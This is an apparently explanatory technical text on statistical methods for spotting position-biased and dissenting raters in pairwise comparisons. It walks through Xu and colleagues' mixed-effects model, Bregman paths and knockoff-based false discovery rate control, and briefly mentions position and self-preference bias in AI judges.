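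Hunt describes an earlier experiment that gave stronger support. In 1956 Mitchell had people compare four pairs of whiskey samples, ranging from very different to identical. The preference for the first sample grew as the samples became more alike, and was highly significant for the identical pair. These tests concern tasting order rather than position on a screen, but they are consistent with raters choosing by position when unsure.

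The direction of the preference is hard to predict. Hunt cites a 1972 review by Penny, Hunt and Twyman of 463 product tests. People favoured the first product in 145 tests and the second in 165, with no real difference in the other 153. The review did not report sample sizes, so some of those preferences may have been due to chance.

Recent preference data for language models often show little average bias toward the first or second answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). The mean over 40,476 comparisons was −0.003. For the 8,857 comparisons about computer code, it was −0.128, which is small but more than six standard errors from zero. The researchers say such a gap could come from the raters or from stronger models' answers appearing more often on one side. *HelpSteer2-Preference*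 (2024) gives the same two explanations for a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer.

An average bias near zero can also hide biased individuals. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. The model labelled A won 49.94% of them, but the result would be about the same if half the voters always clicked left and the other half always right. Zilinskas and colleagues also note that the figure is consistent with the dataset's balanced construction, so it may partly reflect how the data were assembled.

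When the rater is a program, the organiser can measure position bias directly by showing it every pair in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second. The bias was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness. A program's γ may therefore vary with the question it is asked.

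The strongest recent human preference for one side comes from a tool for programmers. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 1,642 users two code suggestions, one above the other in random order. Users pressed Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, and they chose the upper one 86% of the time. Their median decision time was six seconds, which the researchers see as evidence that the choice was not automatic. Six seconds may also be enough to read the upper suggestion, find it good enough and accept it without reading the lower one.

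An 86:14 split corresponds to an average γ of 0.72. Either most users leaned towards the top, or those who did cast most of the votes. If most users leaned that way, it is wrong to assume that the typical rater has a γ of zero, and each person's lean can hardly be measured from only about seven votes. The organiser can instead add one side term that all raters share, so that γ measures how far a rater departs from the usual lean. But a rater with the usual lean then looks normal, even if they never read the second answer.

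## Measuring how far a rater departs from the common ranking

A rater who always votes for the worse item will click left about as often as right, as long as the software places items at random. No test for position bias will catch that rater. In 2016 Xu and colleagues therefore gave each rater their own item scores as well as a lean γ towards one side. When a rater sees item i on the left and item j on the right, the vote is

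y = (θᵢ + δᵢ) − (θⱼ + δⱼ) + γ + ε

As before, y is +1 for a left click and −1 for a right click, θ holds the common scores, and ε is noise. The preference deviation δᵢ is how far this rater's score for item i is above or below the common score, so the rater's own score is θᵢ + δᵢ. The researchers call this a mixed-effects model because it combines shared scores with terms that vary from rater to rater.

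The deviations are hard to estimate because there are so many of them. World College has 261 colleges and 340 raters, which makes 88,740 deviations, but only 8,823 votes. With that much freedom, the model could reproduce nearly every vote and still predict new ones badly. Xu and colleagues assume that most raters have no deviation at all, and they build this assumption into the fit with a penalty:

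penalty = Σ |γ| + Σ ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Both sums run over the raters, and ‖δ‖ is the length of one rater's list of deviations. Because the penalty applies to the whole list (a group penalty), a rater's deviations are either all zero or can all be nonzero. This works well for detecting raters who rank the items differently overall. A separate penalty on each entry would be better for finding raters who vote normally except on one or two items.

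### Releasing raters one at a time

Xu and colleagues fit the model with an algorithm called Linearized Bregman Iteration. It starts from the common ranking alone, with δ and γ at zero for everybody, and then repeats three steps:

1. Subtract from each vote whatever the rater's current δ and γ explain, and refit the common scores to the rest by least squares.
2. Work out the error of each vote, meaning the part that the current model does not explain. Add it to the rater's running total for the left item and subtract it from their total for the right item. A separate total for γ simply adds up the errors. Before entering any total, each error is multiplied by α/m, where α is a small step size and m is the number of votes in the whole dataset.
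3. Measure the length ‖z‖ of the rater's list of item totals, z. If it is 1 or less, δ stays at zero. If it is more than 1, set δ = κ(1 − 1/‖z‖)z, which releases the rater. Treat γ the same way, using its own total.

The constant κ controls how quickly a rater's δ grows after release. A single run produces the whole regularisation path, and the algorithm's position on that path is t, the number of steps multiplied by α.

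The three items scored earlier (A at 0.47, B at −0.07 and C at −0.40) show who comes out first. Suppose the dataset contains 600 votes, and hold the common scores fixed for simplicity. A reversed rater always votes C over B over A. The common scores predict 0.53 for A against B, so that vote has an error of −1.53. The errors for B against C and A against C are −1.33 and −1.87. One vote on each pair therefore changes A's total by −3.40, B's by +0.20 and C's by +3.20, before the multiplication by α/600. The length of that list is 4.67. For a rater who always votes A over B over C, the same calculation gives 1.02. Voting on the same three pairs again adds the same amounts, so the release times are:

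| Rater | Votes cast | Released at about |
|---|---|---|
| Always C over B over A | 30 | t = 13 |
| Always C over B over A | 6 | t = 64 |
| Always A over B over C | 30 | t = 59 |
| Always A over B over C | 150 | t = 12 |

The totals grow with the size of the errors and the number of votes, so a rater removed early usually has both a large deviation and many votes. Six reversed votes are weak evidence, and the algorithm is slow to act on them.

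In the last row, the first rater released has never voted against the common ranking. The crowd prefers A to B 80% of the time, and this rater chooses A every time. The model counts this extra consistency as a deviation because the rater's own scores are more spread out than the common ones. An organiser who removed raters in order of release would therefore remove the most careful one first.

In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the raters released first had cast many votes and had rankings far from the common one. The Human Age data showed the same pattern. Of the nine raters whose rankings the paper displays, the three released early had nearly reversed the common order, while the three released late nearly matched it.

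### Why not use an ordinary penalty?

The LASSO, a more familiar way to keep most values at zero, minimises the squared error plus a penalty. It requires solving a new problem for each size of penalty, and it also shrinks the values it doesn't set to zero. *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) compares the LASSO with the Bregman method on a single observed value, such as 0.5. Both estimates stay at zero until t = 2. The Bregman estimate then jumps to 0.5 and stays there, whereas the LASSO estimate has reached only 0.25 by t = 4. The linearized version of the Bregman method climbs to 0.5 gradually, and faster with a larger κ.

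That shrinkage could make a reversed rater look like a random clicker. A fully reversed rater has δ = −2θ, which flips the sign of every common score. Halving this deviation gives δ = −θ, which makes all of the rater's own scores zero.

The advantage is limited, because Osher and colleagues prove that the Bregman path finds the right non-zero values only under certain conditions, including that the data determine those values uniquely. The average World College rater cast 26 votes, too few to determine scores for 261 colleges. If the software drew pairs at random, those votes would involve only about 47 different colleges. For colleges the rater never saw, the rater's running total never changes, δ stays at zero, and the rater's "own" score equals the common one. Any comparison of a rater's ranking with the crowd's should therefore leave out items that the rater never saw.

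### When to stop

If the algorithm runs for long enough, it lets every rater depart from the common ranking and starts fitting noise. Osher and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the estimates first approach the true values and then move away from them, once the model fits the data more closely than the noise justifies. Their proposed stopping rules need an estimate of the noise level. Xu and colleagues use cross-validation instead. They split the votes into several parts and leave out each part in turn, running the algorithm on the rest and measuring how well each point on the path predicts the omitted votes. They then choose the t with the smallest average error.

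Cross-validation chooses a stopping point that predicts well, but that point can still release the wrong raters. If an ordinary rater with hundreds of votes is released, the estimated deviation will be close to zero because there are so many votes. The release then does little harm to the predictions, so cross-validation does little to prevent it. Raters with many votes also have more influence on the stopping point, because the error is averaged over votes. Limiting false flags requires a separate procedure.

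### Reading a released rater's scores

Release indicates that a rater may differ from the crowd, but not how. A simple calculation helps. It follows from the model's equation, although Xu and colleagues do not propose it. Fit a straight line through the origin to the rater's own scores, with the common scores on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is

b = Σ (θᵢ + δᵢ)θᵢ / Σ θᵢ² = 1 + Σ δᵢθᵢ / Σ θᵢ²

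and the leftover for each item is θᵢ + δᵢ − bθᵢ, the part of the rater's score that no stretching or flipping of the common ranking can reproduce. Five items with common scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 give these examples:

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | Slope | Length of leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Unusually consistent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
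| Random clicker | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fully reversed | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Different criterion | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 |

A slope near 1 is typical, a slope near 0 suggests inattention, and a slope near −1 means the rater has reversed the ranking. A slope well above 1 is good, because the rater follows the common ranking more consistently than most people do.

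The random clicker and the rater with a different criterion both have a slope of 0, so distinguishing them requires the leftover as well. For the rater with a different criterion, the leftover's length is 0.63, the same as that of the common scores, so this rater has preferences as strong as the crowd's but orders the items in an unrelated way. A rater who judged photographs by color when everyone else judged them by sharpness might produce this pattern, but so might a rater who wanted B and E to win, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

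Chance always produces some leftover. If a rater casts 150 random votes on the 30 Human Age photographs and the organiser fits that rater's scores by plain least squares, the vector of scores will typically be about two thirds as long as the vector of common scores. A leftover counts as evidence of a different criterion only if it is clearly longer than that.

### How well the model predicts votes

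Xu and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to 70% of the votes and predicting the other 30%, and they repeated this 20 times with different random splits. For Image Quality they used only the pictures derived from one original. Average errors on the held-out votes were:

| Data | Common ranking alone | With δ and γ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.1298 | 0.0948 |
| Human Age | 0.5716 | 0.4455 |
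| Image Quality (one original) | 0.5135 | 0.3241 |
| World College | 0.8217 | 0.7199 |

These figures match the average squared difference between vote and prediction. They cannot be shares of wrongly predicted votes, because an error of 0.57 would then be worse than tossing a coin. Real votes are all +1 or −1, so predicting a tie every time would give an error of 1. The common ranking therefore explains about 43% of the variation in the Human Age votes, and the full model about 55%. For World College, the percentages are 18% and 28%.

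The simulation had 500 raters, 30 items and 150,494 comparisons. Each rater had a 40% chance of a position bias and, separately, a 40% chance of a preference deviation. The settings imply that noise contributed 0.090 to the squared error, position bias 0.016 and preference deviations 0.024, for a total of 0.130, almost exactly the error of the common ranking. No method could get below the 0.090 from noise, so the full model removed nearly 90% of the removable error, even though only 36% of the raters had neither a bias nor a deviation. But the votes came from the same linear model that the researchers then fitted, and each vote was a number on a continuous scale, which is more informative than a click on the preferred item.

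In the real datasets, position bias accounts for a good part of the improvement. If the software places items at random, fitting a rater's γ correctly lowers that rater's average squared error by γ². The click counts that Xu and colleagues publish for the ten most position-biased raters imply a reduction of about 0.05 in Human Age, out of a total improvement of 0.13, and about 0.06 out of 0.10 in World College. Xu and colleagues do not report results for a model with γ but no δ, so it is uncertain how much personal rankings contribute on their own.

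The model identified only seven of the 340 World College raters as having a preference deviation. Others also had fairly large estimated deviations, but according to Xu and colleagues, they had cast too few votes for the estimates to be reliable. The 333 raters who weren't identified therefore did not necessarily agree about which colleges are attractive.

All of these tests measure prediction rather than how accurately the method detects deviating raters. In the simulation, the researchers knew which raters deviated, but they do not report how many of them the method found or how many ordinary raters it wrongly flagged. The real datasets have no record of which raters deviated, so detection cannot be checked against them.

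Two years later Xu and colleagues added two versions of the model that treat a vote as a chance event. One uses the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and the other the normal curve of Thurstone–Mosteller. They also switched to a different measure of error, the mismatch ratio, which is the share of held-out votes where the model predicts the wrong winner:

| Data | Common ranking alone | Linear model | Logistic model | Normal model |
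|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Quality (one original) | 18.7% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| World College | 31.1% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 26.2% |

For the same ranking method on the same World College votes, the error is 0.82 in the 2016 paper and 31.1% in the 2018 paper, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. The 2018 figures are easier to interpret because they are percentages of wrong predictions. Adding personal terms lowers the error for colleges from 31% to about 26%.

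The 2018 paper also shows how much the number of flagged raters depends on how the model is fitted. The linear model flagged nine World College raters, and the other two versions flagged more, but the first nine were the same people in all three. The order in which raters are flagged thus seems to vary less than the number flagged, so an organiser with time to inspect only a few could start at the top of the list.

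### When a one-sided clicker looks like a dissenter

The model has separate terms for position bias and personal ranking, but a squared-error fit does not always separate them. Of the first ten raters whom the model allowed a preference deviation in the Image Quality votes, nine always or almost always clicked one side. Their estimated scores for the pictures were all close to zero. A rater whose scores are all zero is exactly ‖θ‖ from the common ranking, so these nine were all at nearly the same distance from it. An organiser who looked only at δ might have concluded that they had unusual preferences.

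A small example shows why. Suppose three items have common scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a rater sees each pair in both orders and clicks left all six times. Every vote is then +1. With γ = 1 and no δ, the linear model predicts 1 plus the score difference:

| Left item | Right item | Score difference | Prediction with γ = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | −1 | 0 | 1 |
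| B | C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | A | −2 | −1 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 12, and no other value of γ gives a lower total. The predictions still vary with the common scores, although this rater's votes never change. Setting δ = −θ cancels the common scores for this rater, so every prediction is exactly 1 and the error is zero. The linear model therefore fits a one-sided clicker much better with a personal ranking in which all items are equal.

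In the logistic model, γ alone can account for all six votes. With γ = 10 and δ = 0, even the least likely vote, for C on the left over A on the right, has probability 1/(1 + exp(−(−2 + 10))) = 0.9997. A lean this strong outweighs the score differences, so δ could barely improve the fit. The fit keeps improving slightly as γ grows, so only early stopping keeps γ finite, and the organiser should not read much into its exact size.

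Xu and colleagues (2018) confirm that the logistic and normal models no longer rank the nine one-sided clickers highest for preference deviations. The same ten raters still had the strongest position bias under all three models. On these votes, the logistic model made about a third fewer wrong predictions than the linear one, a much bigger improvement than for World College.

The researchers did not see the same confusion in their other datasets, which they attribute to one-sided clickers casting fewer votes there. That explanation looks incomplete, because one rater in the World College dataset clicked left 148 times and never right, while the busiest always-left rater in the Image Quality example cast 96 votes. Those 96 votes covered only 16 pictures, so each picture came up about 12 times. The 148 votes covered 261 colleges, or about one appearance each, so the running total for any single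 college had little chance to build up.

An organiser who prefers the linear model for its speed can still avoid most of the trouble by checking γ before interpreting δ. One-sided and random clickers both have a slope near 0 and little leftover, but γ is close to 1 or −1 for one-sided clickers and close to 0 for random ones.

### Raters with few votes

Twenty-six votes are too few to estimate a rater's full personal ranking. In World College, an ordinary rater's votes leave an average squared error of about 0.82, and a fully reversed rater's would leave about 1.53. A rater seldom sees the same college twice, so errors have little chance to cancel. As a result, an ordinary rater with about 50 votes would reach the release threshold about as soon as a fully reversed rater with 26.

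Estimating only the slope takes far fewer votes. The organiser can fit it by regressing the rater's votes on the differences between the common scores. For a random clicker with N votes, the standard error is roughly 1/√(N × g), where g is the average squared score difference. The value of g is about 0.43 in Human Age and 0.18 in World College. With 150 Human Age votes, the standard error is 0.12, which is small enough for the organiser to tell slopes of 1, 0 and −1 apart. With 26 World College votes, it is 0.46, so the organiser could usually tell a fully reversed rater from an ordinary one but would often be unsure about a random clicker.

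Researchers who use language models as raters have adopted models of this kind. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a slope for each AI judge. A judge with a slope near 0 votes almost at random. They stress that the slope measures how strongly a judge responds to the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is right. In their simulations, a model that ignored differences in slope between judges produced overconfident intervals, which missed the true scores more often as the number of votes grew.

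They allow only positive slopes, so a larger slope always means a more discerning judge. In a crowd of people, that restriction would hide reversed raters. The closest permitted slope for such a rater is just above 0, so someone who misread the question would look like someone clicking at random.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes each AI judge by a slope on the panel's consensus, a tendency towards one of the two answers, and the spread of the remaining variation. These correspond closely to the slope, position bias and leftover described above. The method also pulls each slope towards 1 unless there is good evidence for another value, so it treats a judge with few votes as typical by default. This is a sensible precaution for human raters too, but the model also rules out negative slopes.

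Describing items by their features also reduces the number of votes needed. Xu and colleagues took ratings of 100 films by 420 people, turned them into pairwise comparisons, and estimated deviations for 18 genres instead of 100 films. If a rater disliked a few horror films, the model would then predict lower scores from that rater for all other horror films. Personal terms reduced the mismatch ratio from 43.6% to about 33%, even though every test comparison included at least one film that was missing from the training data. They also pooled raters by occupation and found that farmers, artists and tradespeople departed furthest from the common taste. However, estimating deviations by genre makes it impossible to identify a rater with a grudge against one film.

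If the organiser knows which bias to look for, a single number can measure a rater's deviation. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the logistic model for a judge's preference for language models from its own provider. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is 0.41, which would turn an even contest into a 60:40 split in favour of an OpenAI model. This estimate deserves caution because it comes from GPT-4's own judgments, and one rater's votes cannot show whether the rater overrates an item or the item is better. A deviation has to be measured against other raters who compared the same items.

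All of these shortcuts limit the form a deviation can take, while the sparsity assumption limits how many raters deviate. That assumption is more reasonable for judging ages than for choosing colleges.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that everybody's preferences combine a small number of shared patterns, so each rater's estimate can draw on comparisons from raters with similar tastes. Even so, it describes testing one person's preference between two items as typically harder than testing the average preference. Xu and colleagues consider shared patterns a poor fit for crowds in which most people agree and a few differ sharply.

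The other option is to let every rater deviate a little. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model to compare synthetic voices, with a side bias and a personal view of each system for every listener. Such models usually assume that the deviations follow a bell curve around zero. Raters with few votes then get estimates close to zero, but no estimate is exactly zero, so the model does not produce a list of flagged raters and the organiser has to decide how large a deviation is too large.

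## Choosing the cut-off and limiting false accusations

A regularisation path ranks raters by suspicion, but it eventually flags everyone, so the organiser has to choose where to stop. Even unbiased raters lean slightly to one side by chance, and some lean more than raters who really are biased. Any cut-off will therefore probably flag some unbiased raters.

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, showed that a path can mix real effects with noise. They simulated 1,010 observations and 1,000 variables, of which 200 had a strong effect. On average, the LASSO picked about 32 real effects before its first false one, and by the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were false. They attribute this mainly to the way the LASSO shrinks its estimates. The problem is milder in crowd data, because Human Age has about 150 votes for each rater's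 γ rather than one observation per variable, but chance still mixes real effects and noise in the order of selection.

Stopping where the model best predicts left-out votes tends to flag too many raters. Take a rater with 100 votes, and ignore the items for simplicity. If each vote is left out in turn, the rater's average lean predicts the missing votes better than assuming no lean whenever the split is 58:42 or more uneven. An unbiased rater produces such a split 13% of the time, so about 40 of 300 unbiased raters would be falsely flagged. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves a related result: the penalty that predicts best includes many noise variables, and selecting the right variables requires a larger penalty.

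### The false discovery rate

Testing each rater at the 5% level does not keep the list clean either. Suppose 40 of 340 raters have a position bias and the test finds 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 300, which is 15 people, so 32% of the 47 flagged raters are unbiased. The false discovery rate measures this share directly:

FDR = expected value of V / max(R, 1)

R is the number of flagged raters, and V is the number of those whose true γ is zero. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the list is empty. With a target of 10%, a list of 100 raters should contain, on average, at most about ten unbiased raters.

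Xu and colleagues write that this holds "with high probability". That claim is too strong, because a limit on the average proportion of false flags does not limit the proportion in any single list. If each of 20 flags had an independent 10% chance of being false, four or more would be false 13% of the time.

### The knockoff filter, step by step

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, proposed a way to meet such a target without knowing how many real effects there are. They give every variable a decoy that has no effect and count how often the decoys look important. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to position bias:

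1. Build a decoy for each rater. The model represents a rater as a column of numbers, with a 1 for each vote the rater cast and a 0 for every other vote. The decoy is another column of the same length, calculated without using the votes' outcomes.
2. Run the path with the real and decoy columns together, and note the time t at which each one enters. Let Z = 1/t for the rater and Z′ = 1/t for the decoy, so that a larger value means an earlier entry.
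3. Calculate W = max(Z, Z′) × sign(Z − Z′) for each rater. If the rater enters at t = 0.5 and the decoy at t = 2, W is +2. If the decoy enters at 0.5 and the rater at 2, W is −2.
4. Find the smallest positive cut-off c at which the estimated share of false flags is no more than the target q, and flag every rater with W ≥ c.

The decoys have to satisfy three conditions. Write A for the matrix of rater columns, Ã for the decoys and D for the matrix that records which items appeared on the left and right in each vote:

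ÃᵀÃ = AᵀA,  AᵀÃ = AᵀA − diag(s),  DᵀÃ = DᵀA

Each decoy then has the same correlations with the items and with other raters as the real column. The method makes the numbers in s as large as it can to keep each decoy different from its own rater.

Making decoys by shuffling the real columns is simpler but destroys these correlations. In a simulation by Barber and Candès with a target false discovery rate of 20%, the actual rate was 46% with shuffled decoys and 12% with proper ones.

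For an unbiased rater, only chance decides whether the rater or the decoy enters first, so each should win half the time. The number of decoys that win beyond the cut-off therefore estimates the number of unbiased raters who do. There are two versions of the cut-off:

plain knockoff: (number with W ≤ −c) / (number with W ≥ c) ≤ q

knockoff+: (1 + number with W ≤ −c) / (number with W ≥ c) ≤ q

Suppose the target is 10% and the organiser works down the list from the largest absolute value of W:

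| Raters who won so far | Decoys that won so far | Plain estimate | Knockoff+ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 14 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 14 | 1 | 7% | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 24 | 2 | 8% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 3 | 12.5% | 17% |

If the estimates stay above 10% from there on, the plain version flags 24 raters and knockoff+ flags 20.

The extra 1 matters when the list is short. If nobody in the crowd is biased, the rater with the largest absolute W still beats the decoy half the time, and the plain version then falsely flags at least one person. Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, prove that at targets such as 5%, 10% and 20%, replacing the 1 with a smaller number either leaves the cut-off unchanged or breaks the guarantee in some cases.

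However, knockoff+ can't produce a short list. With a 10% target, the extra 1 means at least ten raters must be above the cut-off even if no decoy wins, so the method flags either nobody or at least ten people. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) describes this as a threshold phenomenon and adds a fallback test that can flag fewer raters while keeping the guarantee. The fallback test would suit a crowd with only a few biased raters.

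### What the theorem guarantees

For knockoff+, Xu and colleagues state that the false discovery rate is at most q. For the plain version they limit a slightly different quantity:

expected value of V / (R + 1/q) ≤ q

With a 10% target, this adds ten to the number of flags before calculating the share. The difference is negligible for a list of 500 but large for a list of six.

One easily met condition is that the number of votes must be at least the number of items plus twice the number of raters. For World College, the minimum is 941 votes, and the dataset has 8,823.

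The noise is more of a problem. The proof relies on Barber and Candès's argument, which requires normally distributed noise with the same variance for every observation. The noise in a vote of +1 or −1 is not normally distributed, and its variance depends on how evenly the two items are matched. The variance is 1 if they are evenly matched, but only 0.19 if one of them wins 95% of the time.

The shape of the distribution matters less for raters with many votes, because a sum of many votes is close to normal. *Whiteout* (Li and Fithian, 2021) extends the method to any set of estimates that become approximately normal as data accumulate, but one or two votes from a rater are too few for that approximation.

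Barber and Candès also tested a hard case, in which the noise was far from normal and the variables, like a rater's column, were zero for most observations. With a target of 20%, the false discovery rate was 25.7% for the plain version and 20.3% for knockoff+. This is reassuring for knockoff+, although their noise had occasional extreme values, unlike votes of +1 and −1.

Unequal noise between raters could be a more serious problem. A decoy's column is normally spread over the whole crowd's votes, so its noise is about average, whereas a real rater's noise depends on how well the common ranking fits that rater. In Human Age, the common ranking leaves an average squared error of 0.57 per vote, but it would leave about 1.43 for a random clicker and 2.29 for a fully reversed rater. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a random clicker with no preference for either side would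 beat the decoy about 64% of the time, and a reversed rater about 70%, instead of the 50% that the theorem requires. The gap is wider among the large values of W, which produce the flags. The filter may therefore flag some people for position bias when they only have unusual tastes.

### The simulation

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on 100 unbiased and 50 biased simulated raters who compared 16 items. The unbiased raters misjudged 10% to 40% of pairs, and position had a 10% to 40% chance of affecting a biased rater's vote. They ran each of the 16 combinations of these two rates 100 times with a target of 10%.

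| Path | False discovery rate | Biased raters found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bregman | 9.7% to 12.6% | 48.4 to 50.0 |
| LASSO | 9.5% to 12.4% | 48.4 to 50.0 |

With either path, the rate was above 10% in 14 of the 16 combinations. These rates may still be within the guarantee, because the researchers seem to have used the plain cut-off, which allows a rate of nearly 12% for lists of about 56 raters.

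The filter found about 97% of the biased raters, whether the unbiased raters made mistakes on 10% of pairs or on 40%. This result is harder to explain, because sixteen items make only 120 pairs. If a biased rater judged each pair once and clicked by side on 10% of them, the expected split between the two sides would be 55:45, and detecting that split four times out of five takes about 780 votes. The simulated raters must have cast more votes, or had a stronger bias, than this reading of the description implies.

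All the unbiased raters in a run also had the same error rate, so the simulation provides little evidence about a crowd that mixes careful people, random clickers and dissenters.

### The flags in real data

With the same 10% target, Xu and colleagues flagged 17 of 94 raters in Human Age, 6 of 346 in Reading Level and 36 of 340 in World College. In Image Quality, they examined one original picture and flagged 20 of its raters. The Bregman and LASSO paths gave identical lists, but this is weak confirmation because both used the same votes and model.

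The researchers must have used the plain cut-off for Reading Level, because they flagged six raters there and knockoff+ cannot flag fewer than ten at this target. They presumably used it for the other datasets too.

A simpler method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995), sorts the raters from smallest to largest p-value, which here is the chance that an unbiased rater would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r / (number of raters), and flags the first r raters.

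If the software places the items by tossing a fair coin, an unbiased rater's clicks also behave like fair coin tosses, even if the rater votes at random or disagrees with everyone. The procedure then limits the false discovery rate without assuming normal noise, but it ignores the items, so it needs more votes to detect the same bias.

The published click counts are enough to work out which of the flags would survive this test:

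| Dataset | Flags | 10% of the flags | Approximate false flags the plain guarantee allows | Flags that survive a test of click counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Age | 17 | 1.7 | 2.7 | At least 15 |
| Reading Level | 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Probably none |
| Image Quality (one original) | 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | At least 18 |
| World College | 36 | 3.6 | 4.6 | At least 22 |

The last column gives minimums because the researchers do not list click counts for the raters they did not flag, and any other uneven splits among those raters would make the test more generous.

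On Human Age, 15 of the 17 flags are hard to explain by chance. The two doubtful ones are raters with splits of 5:14 and 32:48.

The evidence of bias in the Reading Level data is much weaker. The most uneven split, relative to the number of votes, is 19:3. An unbiased rater would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 1,200 tries, so one such split among 346 raters could plausibly be chance. Xu and colleagues concluded that the crowd was of fairly high quality because only six raters were flagged. But with 23 votes per rater, few would be flagged even if many had a moderate bias.

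In World College, the flagged raters were 11% of the crowd but cast 23% of the votes. Fifteen of them clicked the same side at least 17 times and never the other, so there is little doubt that those fifteen were flagged correctly.

### Flags that rest on one vote or a slight lean

Six of the World College flags could never survive the test of click counts, because an unbiased rater would produce such splits more than 10% of the time:

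| Left clicks | Right clicks | Chance of a split at least this uneven without bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 13 | 9 | 52% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 18% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |

Scaling may explain how the filter can flag somebody for a single click. Barber and Candès scale all variables to the same length, which for a rater means dividing the unexplained lean by the square root of the number of votes. If Xu and colleagues did the same, one click counts for 1.0 before adjusting for the items, and 26 clicks on the same side count for 5.1. The single click can only rise above 1.0 if the rater chose a college on the left with a lower common score than the one on the right, in which case the flag would rest on one surprising choice.

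A valid test of click counts avoids this problem because it can't flag a rater on so few votes. At a 10% false discovery rate target, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure never flags a rater with four votes or fewer, since even four clicks all on the same side happen by chance 12.5% of the time. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) reports the same limit in a test of whether individual prompts distinguish good language models from bad ones. With six comparisons per prompt, the smallest p-value its standard test could give was 1/7, so the procedure could not select any prompt.

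The organiser can exclude raters with few votes from testing and still use their votes in the ranking, but should do this before looking at which sides they clicked. Deleting these raters from a finished list of flags may leave a larger share of false flags among those who remain, and the original guarantee no longer applies.

Rater 320 clicked left 253 times and right 324 times. The test of click counts flags this rater because 577 votes are enough to detect a small lean. The estimated γ is about −0.12, which is what would result from clicking right without looking on one pair in eight. The lean could still be chance, but if it is real, flagging rater 320 counts as a correct discovery, just like flagging the rater who clicked left 148 times and never right, even though most of rater 320's votes probably reflect the colleges being compared.

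Under the false discovery rate, a flag is false only if the rater's γ is exactly zero. As raters cast more votes, smaller biases become detectable, and flagging them still counts as correct. An organiser who wants to act only on serious bias should also set a minimum size, such as a γ of at least 0.3 in either direction, before looking at the results.

Even a correct flag does not prove that a rater was careless or dishonest. A rater who examines every pair but picks the left item when undecided has a nonzero γ. A rater who clicks at random may have a γ of zero, and so may a manipulator who always votes for one college, whichever side it appears on.

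The flags also depend partly on chance, because many different sets of decoys satisfy the three conditions and each can produce a slightly different list. A rater near the cut-off could be flagged in one run and cleared in the next. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) describes how to combine several runs into one list that still meets the target, which seems a sensible precaution before anyone loses pay over a flag.

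### Preference deviations have no such guarantee

Xu and colleagues gave no matching guarantee for the preference deviation δ. Their model with personal rankings uses cross-validation to choose where to stop, and nothing limits the share of ordinary raters on the resulting list.

The organiser wants to know whether a rater's δ, taken as a whole, differs from zero, so a method that tests groups of variables is a natural candidate. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, developed decoys for groups of variables and showed in simulations that they control false discoveries among groups.

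The standard knockoff filter is not straightforward to apply to raters because it requires the votes to determine every effect uniquely. If every rater has a δ, the votes cannot do this, because the organiser can raise an item's common score by 0.1 and lower every rater's deviation for that item by 0.1 without changing any prediction. Sparsity resolves the ambiguity when the organiser fits a path, but the filter's standard proof does not use sparsity. One way around this is to estimate the common scores from a separate set of votes and treat them as known.

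Even then, most crowds have too few votes. World College would need at least 88,400 votes to determine a deviation for every rater and college, ten times as many as it has. Human Age has enough votes in total, but not from every rater. One rater cast 12 votes, too few to determine a personal ranking of 30 photographs.

*Split Knockoffs for Multiple Comparisons* (2023) later applied a false discovery target to the same Human Age votes, but used it to decide which photographs differ in age, not which raters differ from the crowd.

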